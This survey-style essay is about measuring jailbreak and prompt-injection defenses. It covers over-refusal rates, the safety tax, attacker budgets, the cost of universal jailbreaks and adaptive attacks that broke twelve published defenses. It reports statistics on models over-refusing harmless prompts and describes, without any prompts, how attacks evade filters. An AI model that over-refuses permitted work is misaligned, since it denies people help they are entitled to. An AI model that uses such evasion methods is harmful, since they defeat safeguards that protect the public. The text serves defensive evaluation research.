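*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defenses on seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It measured accuracy on 570 multiple-choice questions, attack success under six kinds of jailbreak, and refusals of 500 prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

Mai and colleagues' results for CST, a safety fine-tuning method, on Llama 3 show most clearly that a defense can increase refusals with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell from 66% to 62%, while refusals of the harmless-looking prompts rose from 19% to 95%. Attacks rarely worked on the model before CST and worked slightly more often afterwards, so it gained no protection. On GPT-4, a reminder to be safe raised accuracy from 77% to 82% but also raised refusals from 9% to 22%. Mai and colleagues suspect that such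 prompts made GPT-4 reason for longer.

Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. An older Mistral model's accuracy rose from 18% to 50% after a defense called SafeUnlearn was applied. The raw responses showed that the model had learned to put its answers in the required format but had not become more knowledgeable. The grader had been counting badly formatted answers as wrong.

To compare defenses overall, Mai and colleagues took the geometric mean of accuracy, the share of attacks that failed, and the share of harmless-looking prompts that the model answered. SafeUnlearn came first with 0.65, barely above the 0.63 for no defense. But the 0.63 is an average over all seven models, and SafeUnlearn was available for only two. The published figures give those two models about 0.49 without the defense, so SafeUnlearn helped much more than the ranking suggests. CST's score of 0.31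 is for Llama 3 alone, so it should be compared with that model's undefended score of about 0.81.

In both studies, PPL preserved accuracy and some defenses greatly increased refusals, but the results for Self-Reminder differed. Mai and colleagues found that it raised refusals on Llama 3 from 19% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised them from 5% to 12% on Llama 3.1 and lowered them on Qwen2. The studies used different models and different tests. Mai and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal even if it apologized and then helped, and half of their prompts came from a set labeled "controversial", which some people would want a model to refuse.

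### Which requests, and whose

The number of refusals PPL adds depends heavily on the test prompts. It added none in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study it added 10 to 14 percentage points on XSTest and more than 40 on chat messages. The two teams may have used different thresholds, but the gap between prompt sets is large even within the 2026 study. A likely reason is that researchers write test prompts in clean sentences, while real users make typos, paste in fragments and switch languages. A language model can assign low probability to all of these.

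For most other defenses the difference runs the other way. SmoothLLM on Qwen2 refused 14.9% of XSTest prompts and 3.5% of chat messages, as one would expect, since XSTest exists to provoke mistakes. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real customers get refused. That depends on the mix of requests:

overall refusal rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where wᵢ is the share of traffic that comes from group i and rᵢ is the refusal rate for that group. Suppose a defense refuses 20% of borderline requests and 0.1% of everything else. If one request in 200 is borderline, the overall rate is about 0.2%. A critic could truthfully quote 20% and the developer could truthfully quote 0.2%.

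A figure measured on production traffic is the best guide to the total burden on users, but only the operator can measure it, as Anthropic did when it calibrated its Constitutional Classifiers. Public chat samples are a substitute that outsiders can check. Borderline prompts test whether a defense can tell a dangerous request from one that merely sounds dangerous. This takes a few hundred prompts, while production traffic might require many thousands.

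Averages can also hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose biology researchers send one request in a thousand and a filter refuses 60% of those requests. The researchers would find the product close to useless, but the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.06 percentage points. A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about two of theirs, so the operator would probably never notice the problem.

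LlamaGuard's results on Qwen2 follow this pattern. It lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points across the five tests, but the loss was 33 points in health, 21 in law and almost nothing elsewhere. Xu and colleagues tested LlamaGuard on math and logic and found little or no loss, which fits these numbers. Anyone who read only their result would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the filter was harmless to users in general.

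The remedy is to sample deliberately from the affected group. The sample must be fairly large, because even if none of 100 requests is refused, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence).

### FORTRESS: two scores from paired prompts

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark covering weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. The public set has 500 adversarial prompts, which experienced testers wrote to get past models' safeguards. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. In one pair, about a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, the harmless prompt asks only for an account of what happened. A model that refuses whenever it sees certain words will therefore do badly on the harmless prompts.

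The benchmark reports an average risk score and an over-refusal score separately, and lower is better for both. For the risk score, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial prompt, such as whether a response gives specific instructions. Three judge models vote on each question, and the score is the average percentage of questions that get a yes. It is not an attack success rate, since a response can get a yes on only some of the questions. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

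Among 26 models, those with lower risk scores tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score (14.09) and the highest over-refusal score (21.8). DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score (78.05) and refused only 3 of the 500 harmless prompts. (The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's over-refusal score as 0.06, but the results table gives 0.60, and even one refusal would score 0.2.)

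Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard publishes both scores but ranks models by risk alone, with over-refusal in parentheses. In the figures that Scale AI published in September 2025, which differ slightly from the paper's, 8 of the 26 models are on the frontier:

| Model on the frontier | Risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 |
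| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.18 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 4 Opus has only the eighth-lowest risk score, but it refused about one-eleventh as many harmless prompts as the top-ranked model. Many deployers would prefer it, but a reader who looked only at the ranking would miss it. Some differences are too small to trust. Claude Sonnet 4 is on the frontier because its over-refusal score is a hundredth of a point below o1's, and the risk scores have margins of error of about three points. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 53.86 and 3.17, is far behind Claude 4 Opus on both measures.

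Knight and colleagues also break down over-refusal by subject for five open models. Llama 3.1 405B refused 6.9% of the harmless prompts about crime and finance but 3.0% of those about political violence. DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the 180 harmless prompts about weapons and explosives. Most of the harmless prompts are requests for historical or educational information, so a model that refused none of them might still refuse to help a virologist with an experiment. A successor, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), extends the paired design to 1,235 adversarial tasks in English and Korean.

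### The alignment tax

Researchers have long worried that training a model to behave well makes it less capable, and they call the loss an alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study, which found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The survey uses "safety tax" for the same idea. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not support the claim in its definition that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance.

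The losses can be severe. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples from either of two sets. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains longer reasoning. The researchers then measured average accuracy on three math and science tests and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

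| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer but erased all its gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's score by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. On another model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by only 1 point, but it also improved safety less. On a third model, LIMO, it lowered the score by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly, so the version without SafeChain training was better on both measures.

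Huang and colleagues guessed that the distilled DeepSeek model lost so little reasoning ability because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model and resembled its output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this. Rewriting safety examples to match the model's style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary training on DirectRefusal, while maintaining safety. The model lost more reasoning ability when the original examples were further from its style.

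The training method also affects how much ability a model loses. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional parameters. This made models about as safe as training the whole model did, and their reasoning performance stayed close to the original on four benchmarks in math, science and coding. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats the lost ability as forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier, and also uses LoRA to keep the two separate.

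The most recent of these results comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. They define the safety tax as

tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

and try to remove it during training. At each step they calculate one update that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, g. Both are lists of small changes to the model's parameters. If the two conflict (s · g < 0), they remove the conflicting part of the safety update:

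s′ = s − ((s · g) / (g · g)) × g

Otherwise they leave s unchanged. The defense lowered ordinary performance slightly or not at all. Average accuracy on math, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for a model with 7 billion parameters and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. Other safety methods lowered the smaller model's accuracy by two to six points.

This definition, by which the problem looks nearly solved, covers only one of the three losses. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.7% of harmless prompts from three over-refusal tests. After safety training it refused 47.7%, and its safety scores match those of the version that kept its reasoning ability so well. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced refusals to 22.3% and lowered the average safety score from 99 to 96. This version still dominates STAR-1, an earlier method that refused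 35% and scored 94 on safety, but it refuses almost five times as many harmless prompts as the original model.

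## Robustness as a curve over the attacker's budget

Researchers can measure overhead and capability retention without an attacker, but robustness depends as much on the attacker's resources as on the defense. Cryptographers therefore measure a system's work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Trying every possible key will eventually break any ordinary cipher, so an attacker with an unlimited budget has a 100% success rate against strong and weak ciphers alike. But a home computer can try all of the roughly one trillion values of a 40-bit key, while nobody can try all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ values of a 128-bit key.

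Researchers can't calculate a language model's work factor, the effort needed to break it, because nobody can list all possible jailbreaks and one clever sentence may succeed after a million random ones have failed. They have to estimate it by running attacks at a range of budgets and plotting the results as a risk-budget curve. A published attack success rate is one point on that curve, and readers can't tell which point unless they know the budget.

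### What repeated attempts do

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one attempt, 9.6% with ten and 63.4% with a hundred. Three papers could therefore test the same attack on the same model and correctly report different success rates because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

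Real attempts are not independent, for at least two reasons. First, some requests are harder than others, which makes the formula too pessimistic for the defender. If an attack works 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average, but the average chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is only 43%. Second, attackers learn, which makes the formula too optimistic. A refusal may show what triggered it, and the attacker can avoid that in the next prompt.

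Data from He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, show both effects. They measured attack success on 100 harmful requests, averaged over five models. One attack sends random variations of the same prompt. In another, a second language model revises the prompt after each refusal. The formula columns below start from the measured success rate of a single attempt.

| Attempts | Random variation, measured | Formula | Revision, measured | Formula |
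|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 38.3% | 29.8% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 61.9% | 36.8% | 7.7% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 94.5% | 43.0% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 78.6% | over 99.9% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

Random variation succeeds much less often than the formula predicts, as expected when some requests and some models are much harder than others. Revision succeeds more than seven times as often as predicted at five attempts. By 100 attempts the formula is almost exactly right for revision, but only by coincidence, because the early gains from feedback level off when the remaining requests are ones the attack can't crack. Nobody could have predicted either measured column from its first row, so finding the success rate at the larger budget requires running the attack at that budget.

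### Compute as the budget

Some attempts take more compute than others, so Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the attacker's budget in FLOPs and build their whole evaluation around that measure. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) had already reported total FLOPs as a measure of the attacker's effort that doesn't depend on hardware.

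The accounting starts from a standard approximation. Running a model once costs about

C ≈ 2NL

where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. (The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token.) A model with 7 billion parameters that handles 300 tokens uses about 4.2 trillion operations, or 4.2 TFLOPs. An attack that needs gradients, which show how small changes to the prompt would change the output, also has to run calculations backward through the model, at about twice the price.

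For each attack and each model, Ehghaghi and colleagues then calculate two quantities:

R(k) = share of requests on which the attack succeeds within k steps

C(k) = average compute spent per request within k steps

The risk-compute curve plots R(k) against C(k) as k grows. An attack stops at its first success, so easy requests use little of the budget.

Each curve also has two summary figures. Compute to 50% risk is the smallest C(k) at which R(k) reaches one half, or infinity if it never does. Average efficiency is meant to measure how much risk the attacker gains per unit of compute. It is defined as the area under the curve divided by the largest compute spent, which would give the curve's average height. The published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they seem to involve a further division by compute.

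The experiment covered ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each faced up to ten steps of attack on 200 harmful requests from one benchmark and 100 from another, with ten repetitions, though one of the ten models faced only prompts optimized against a smaller model. The three attacks were a gradient attack, which needs access to the model's parameters, iterative refinement by a second language model, and a set of ready-made templates. On the larger benchmark, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model gave these results:

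| Parameters | Gradient attack: TFLOPs to 50% risk | Success after ten steps | Templates: TFLOPs to 50% risk | Success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that require a lot of compute but poorly against those that require little.

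The success rates support this, but the two multiples need careful interpretation. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each run takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the 20-fold increase may therefore come from the extra compute per step, and the attack may need only slightly more steps to succeed against the largest model.

The 2.8-fold figure is also held down by the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that runs at each step and takes the same compute whatever the target. By the formula, a judge reading 2,000 tokens would use 32 TFLOPs, more than the 8.2 reported for the entire attack on the smallest model. The published totals must count less compute for the judge, perhaps because it ran in a compressed form. Even so, the judge must account for most of the 8.2, since a reply from the small model takes only about a quarter of a TFLOP.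 An attacker who can recognize a useful answer wouldn't need the judge, and without it the compute for templates would have risen much more steeply with the target's size.

The other main result is that the curves for Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training cross under iterative refinement. The original model is more robust when the attacker uses little compute, but the safety-trained one is more robust beyond a certain point. A test at a single budget could therefore show either model as more robust, depending on the budget. The summary figures don't show the crossing either, since the safety-trained model does better on both compute to 50% risk (44.8 TFLOPs against 31.3) and attack success after ten steps (75% against 98%).

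The safety-trained model did worse than the original against the gradient attack at every level of compute. After ten steps, the attack succeeded on 67% of requests to the safety-trained model and 36% of requests to the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the safety training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, while the gradient attack produces odd strings of characters unlike anything in that training.

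Did the safety training help, then? A real attacker will use whichever attack works best, so the curve that matters to a defender is the highest one at each budget:

R*(b) = the largest R(b) over all attacks tested

After ten steps, the best of the three attacks succeeded on 98% of requests against the original model and 83% against the safety-trained version. Templates needed the least compute to reach 50% risk against both models, and safety training raised that compute only from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. The training helped only a little, and its failure against the gradient attack matters less than it first appears because attacks that need less compute work better.

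Some curves stop rising as the attacker's budget grows. When prompts were optimized against a small open model and then tried on a larger one, their success rate rose over the first few steps and leveled off at 15%. More compute would probably not have helped the attacker. A defender would much rather see a curve that stays flat at 15% than one that is still rising when it reaches 15%, and a single score can't distinguish the two.

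These curves cover only ten steps, and none of the three attacks was adaptive. Some researchers also disagree about whether making attacks expensive counts as robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defense can protect a system by raising the cost of an attack as well as by lowering its success rate. Boreiko and colleagues worry that when a defense merely makes each trial expensive, researchers may mistake an unfinished search for a secure model. Both positions seem right, because high costs deter attackers, but a cost that comes from slow testing can fall sharply when somebody finds a faster test.

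### Counting calls to the target

FLOPs are a poor measure of the attacker's budget for models such as GPT-4o, whose developers don't publish the number of parameters. He and colleagues instead count target calls, the responses an attacker obtains from the model under attack. They chose this measure because every attack from outside a model has to call it, anyone can count the calls, and calls are scarce, since providers limit usage and suspend suspicious accounts.

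Their protocol gives every attack the same maximum number of calls per request, B, and stops at the first success. ASR@B is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within B calls. The counting rules close several loopholes:

- Ten responses to one batched request count as ten calls.
- Refusals, blocked responses and failed generations count.
- Calls made while an attack is warming up or exploring count.
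- Calls to the attacker's own helper model go in a separate column.

An attack with a fixed list of templates has nothing new to send once it has tried them all. The target models run without randomness, so resending a template would produce the same answer. The protocol reports such an attack at a budget equal to its number of templates.

He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models with up to 100 calls per request. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a search guided by a helper model beat random variation at five calls, by 60.5% to 43.5%. At 100 calls, random variation was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. Which of the two attacks was the stronger test of a defense therefore depended on the number of calls allowed.

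The first gap is 34 of the 200 requests and the second is only nine, so the second is less certain. The same reversal appears in the averages over five models on the other set of requests, where the two attacks tie at 30 calls and random variation leads by seven points at 100. It doesn't appear on GPT-4o, where the guided search still led by 85.0% to 54.5% after 100 calls.

On average, random variation, which uses no helper model, beat six of the seven attacks that use one. Similarly, simple retries outperformed complicated coding agents. A defender who tests only sophisticated attacks can therefore miss a simple one that works.

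The separate column for helper calls shows that the attacker faces a trade-off too. To reach 60% success on the same Llama model, one attack needed a single target call and about 17 helper calls, while iterative refinement needed 13 target calls and about 7 helper calls. Neither dominates the other. An attacker who fears a ban would prefer the first, and an attacker with many stolen accounts and little computing power might prefer the second. If a provider bans accounts sooner, attackers get fewer target calls per account, which pushes them toward methods that replace target calls with private helper calls.

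Counting target calls leaves out the length and price of each call and the human work of writing templates. The protocol also doesn't yet cover attacks that unfold over a conversation.

### Dollars, and the price of a reusable attack

Both studies give the attacker a new budget for each request. An attacker with many requests may do better to search once for a universal jailbreak and reuse it. If one attack takes 100 calls per request, and another takes 10,000 calls to develop and one call per request afterwards, the second takes fewer calls in total from the 102nd request on. A per-request curve would make the second attack look ineffective at first and then extremely effective.

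FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that were their developers' flagships in July 2026. The researchers randomly combined publicly known techniques into 1,000 candidate attacks and tried them on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

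The cost estimate is roughly a product of three terms:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

The estimate assumes that the attacker saves money by first trying each candidate attack on eight requests, then running a full test of 103 only on those that succeed on at least half. If, for illustration, one candidate in 20 passes the trial, the average is about 13 attempts per candidate, an eighth of what it would take to test every candidate fully. The estimate also gives less weight to working attacks that are near-duplicates, because ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated attacks.

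| Model | Headline cost | Careful attacker, by domain | The same without the trial stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

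The headline figure is an average, the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It answers a different question from the next column, which estimates what an attacker who needs only one would spend. This probably explains why FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, when the technical report's estimate for the careful attacker is $206. (The announcement also says that the $58 attack worked in every domain, which the biology result contradicts.)

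Dropping the trial stage multiplies Grok's costs by about five to seven and Gemini's by about six to eleven, with no change to either model. The models' ranking stayed the same under this and every other change of settings that Timm and colleagues tried, so it is much more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts.

The $14,200 is a lower bound inferred from failed attempts, not a measured price. If 1,000 candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, so an attacker searching the same way should expect to try more than about 330. The bound is the same for Claude, for GPT and for biology on the two weaker models, so readers can't tell from it which is hardest to break. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many candidates and none had worked, the bound would have roughly doubled, although the models would have been no safer.

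The bound also applies only to random search with FAR.AI's own tools. According to the announcement, its figures are "not a price anyone would pay on a market". The tests excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

Skill changes the results dramatically. One experienced tester put together 500 candidates by hand from the same techniques. On Grok 4.5, 385 of them were universal in at least one domain, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the counts were 231 and 18. An attacker with that knowledge would pay far less than $58 in usage fees, but the dollar estimate puts no price on the years it took to acquire. (Even the expert's candidates found nothing on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.)

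### Expert hours

Skilled people's time may be the attacker's scarcest resource against the best-defended systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's specialists found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack for the second. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

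Measuring the attacker's budget in expert working time accounts for improvisation, which an automated search can't. It is also easy to understand, since a policymaker may not know that 400 TFLOPs is a small amount of compute, but can picture an expert working for a day.

The time needed to jailbreak a model is still "a pretty rough metric", as Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. It depends on who is attacking, what tools they have and what they already know. A novice would need far longer than either figure. The same team also gains experience with every model, so equal times a year apart would suggest that the later model is harder to break.

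Luck also affects how long a break takes. Suppose that two models are equally hard to break, and that the attacker has the same small chance of success in every minute of work. The second model would still take at least 40 times as long as the first with probability 1/41, or about 2.4%. The difference between ten minutes and seven hours is therefore decent evidence that the second model really was harder to break, especially since the known weakness was no longer enough, but poor evidence that the true ratio is anywhere near 40.

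Differences within one model can be just as large. Davies reports that jailbreaking the same system took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had concentrated their defenses on biology, and a single time for the whole model would have hidden this. In 2026, The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5.

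### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Argument for it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Puts very different attacks on one scale, whatever the hardware | Bans, usage limits and human skill; unknown for many commercial models |
| Target calls | Anyone can count them, and providers can restrict them | Length and price of each call, and work done in private |
| Dollars | Combines several costs in terms that everyone understands | Expertise; changes with prices and with how the attacker searches |
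| Expert hours | Captures creativity, which may be what limits attacks on strong defenses | Differences between experts; few repetitions |

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs convert into energy, time or money by a fixed factor for a given machine or contract. That is reasonable for an attacker who runs an open model on rented computers. It fails for a hosted model, where the attacker pays the provider's price and may lose the account after 50 suspicious messages. Extra computing power doesn't make up for losing the account unless the attacker can use it to practice elsewhere.

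The unit for measuring an attacker's budget should depend on what would stop a real attacker. FLOPs suit models that anyone can download, calls to the target model suit hosted models with usage limits, and hours of human work suit layered defenses that automated attacks can't get through. Dollars are useful for comparing attacks that need different mixes of these resources, as long as researchers also publish the calls, tokens and working hours behind the total.

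The attacker's budget, whatever its unit, affects which defenses are on the frontier. If two defenses have curves that cross, one may be on the frontier for attackers who get ten attempts but not for attackers who get a thousand. A plot of overhead, usefulness and attack success shows results at only one budget, so the caption needs to include that budget.

### How useful the stolen answer is

All these curves treat success as yes or no. But an attacker who gets a vague or wrong answer has gained little. One way to allow for this is to weight each success:

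weighted risk = (u₁J₁ + u₂J₂ + … + uₙJₙ) / n

Each uᵢ is the usefulness of the answer to request i, from 0 to 1. Without the u terms, the formula gives the ordinary attack success rate. If attacks on one system succeed 40% of the time and produce answers of usefulness 0.1, the weighted risk is 4%. If attacks on another succeed 10% of the time and produce answers of usefulness 0.9, the weighted risk is 9%, more than twice as high despite the lower attack success rate.

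In an example that Ehghaghi and colleagues published, the original request was for help with downloading pirated files undetected. By the tenth step, the helper model had revised it into a question about sharing open-source software, which is legal. The target answered, and the judge recorded a success. FAR.AI instructs its human graders not to count an answer if the attack distorted the original goal.

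He and colleagues report a harmfulness score alongside success. The score reflects whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was, but a convincing answer can still be wrong. Their protocol also stops at the first success and scores that answer, while a real attacker with calls left could keep trying for a better one. FAR.AI's leaderboard checks answers for relevance and detail but doesn't directly test their accuracy.

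*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks damage a model's answers less as models become more capable, and concluded that safety arguments for the most advanced models should not rely on this damage. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that its universal jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards. Testing accuracy on dangerous questions is slow and needs experts, so evaluators might instead discount every successful jailbreak by a standard amount. A discount measured on a less capable model would make a more capable one look safer than it is.

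## When attacker and defender budgets do not match

A risk-budget curve covers only the attacks tested. Testing another attack can raise R*(b), the highest success rate of any tested attack with budget b, but can't lower it. Unless the judge makes mistakes, a published attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the rate the best attacker could achieve with the same budget and access. Readers can't tell from a plot whether a low rate comes from a strong defense or a weak test.

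### Four mismatches

The test attacker can differ from the real one in method, access or budget. Testers can also try harder against one defense than against another.

Testing with static attacks overstates a defense's robustness if real attackers adapt, and the size of the error usually differs between defenses. A filter trained on published jailbreaks may stop nearly all of them and very little else, while a defense that wasn't fitted to those jailbreaks may work about as well against new ones as against published ones. A frontier drawn from static attacks can therefore show the filter dominating the sturdier defense, which misrepresents both how safe the options are and which ones are efficient.

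An attacker's access can range from seeing only the model's answers to holding a copy of its parameters. A test overstates a defense's robustness if it gives the attacker less access than real attackers have, and understates it if it gives more. An understated result may lead an operator to reject a filter that outsiders could not have beaten. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defenses for image classifiers against attackers with limited access, since a defense that fails against an attacker with full access might still hold against one without it.

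Testing a defense with only a few attack attempts understates the risk from an attacker who can make many. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an automated attacker tried prompt injections on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra at its low reasoning setting. It succeeded 19.4% of the time with one attempt and 48.4% with ten. A frontier based on one attempt favors defenses with a low initial attack success rate, even if that rate rises steeply with more attempts.

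Unequal testing effort biases a comparison toward whichever defense was tested less. Suppose two defenses are equally strong, and a tester has a 2% chance of breaking either one in any hour of work. Ten hours of testing would have an 18% chance of breaking a defense, and a hundred hours would have an 87% chance. The less tested defense would probably look better, and if both had the same overhead and refusals, the other would no longer be on the frontier. The less tested defense may be the researchers' own, or an obscure rival that nobody attacked properly.

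### What happened to defenses for image classifiers

Researchers learned much of this from image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture that the classifier labels wrongly because of changes too small for people to notice. The usual attacks find those changes by following the classifier's gradients.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference. All nine supposedly withstood attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradients useless to attacks, which then failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Attacks adapted to each defense broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. The six then classified between 0% and 9% of attacked images correctly.

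Ranking the nine defenses by score would wrongly put the partly broken one first. It still got 55% right, but it was tested on handwritten digits, a much easier task than the others, and Athalye and colleagues argue that only practical imperfections kept the ideal attack from reducing its score to zero. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it, got 47% right on a harder set of pictures, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that this robustness was an illusion.

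They also listed five signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason. Two of these are that an attacker with less access does better than one with more, and that an attack allowed to change a picture without limit does not always succeed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers came to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases.

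*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned these lessons into a checklist. It recommends that researchers state exactly which attackers a defense should stop, give the test attacker full knowledge of the defense, try several kinds of attack, and check that each attack runs long enough. It describes the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns against following them blindly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) recounts that AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks, became a popular response to this advice. AutoAttack's settings never change, so it tests every defense the same way.

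In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defenses, even though the papers proposing them had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all 13. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defense.

A standard attack package equalizes effort across defenses, which makes comparisons fair, but it is not adapted to any particular defense. Tailored attacks measure each defense more accurately, but the results depend on the attacker's skill and patience. A trustworthy frontier needs attacks adapted to each defense, with roughly equal effort put into each, which takes a lot of resources.

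The defenses that survived adaptive testing have large drawbacks, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and scales poorly to larger models. Methods with mathematical guarantees need a lot of extra compute, and the guarantees usually cover only some of the changes that are too small for people to notice. A frontier that included only these defenses would look much less attractive than one drawn from the original papers.

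### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that language model researchers had largely forgotten these lessons. Most papers tested defenses against fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or against general-purpose attacks with small budgets. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each. Some of the attacks were automated, and the rest came from a competition with more than 500 participants.

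| Kind of defense | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case; 95% |

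Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. On a standard static test, MetaSecAlign let through 2% of attacks, and the rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1%.

Many of the messages that got past the filters looked like routine office instructions. The filters could not have caught them without also blocking many more harmless messages, so the results affect more than one axis of a frontier. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

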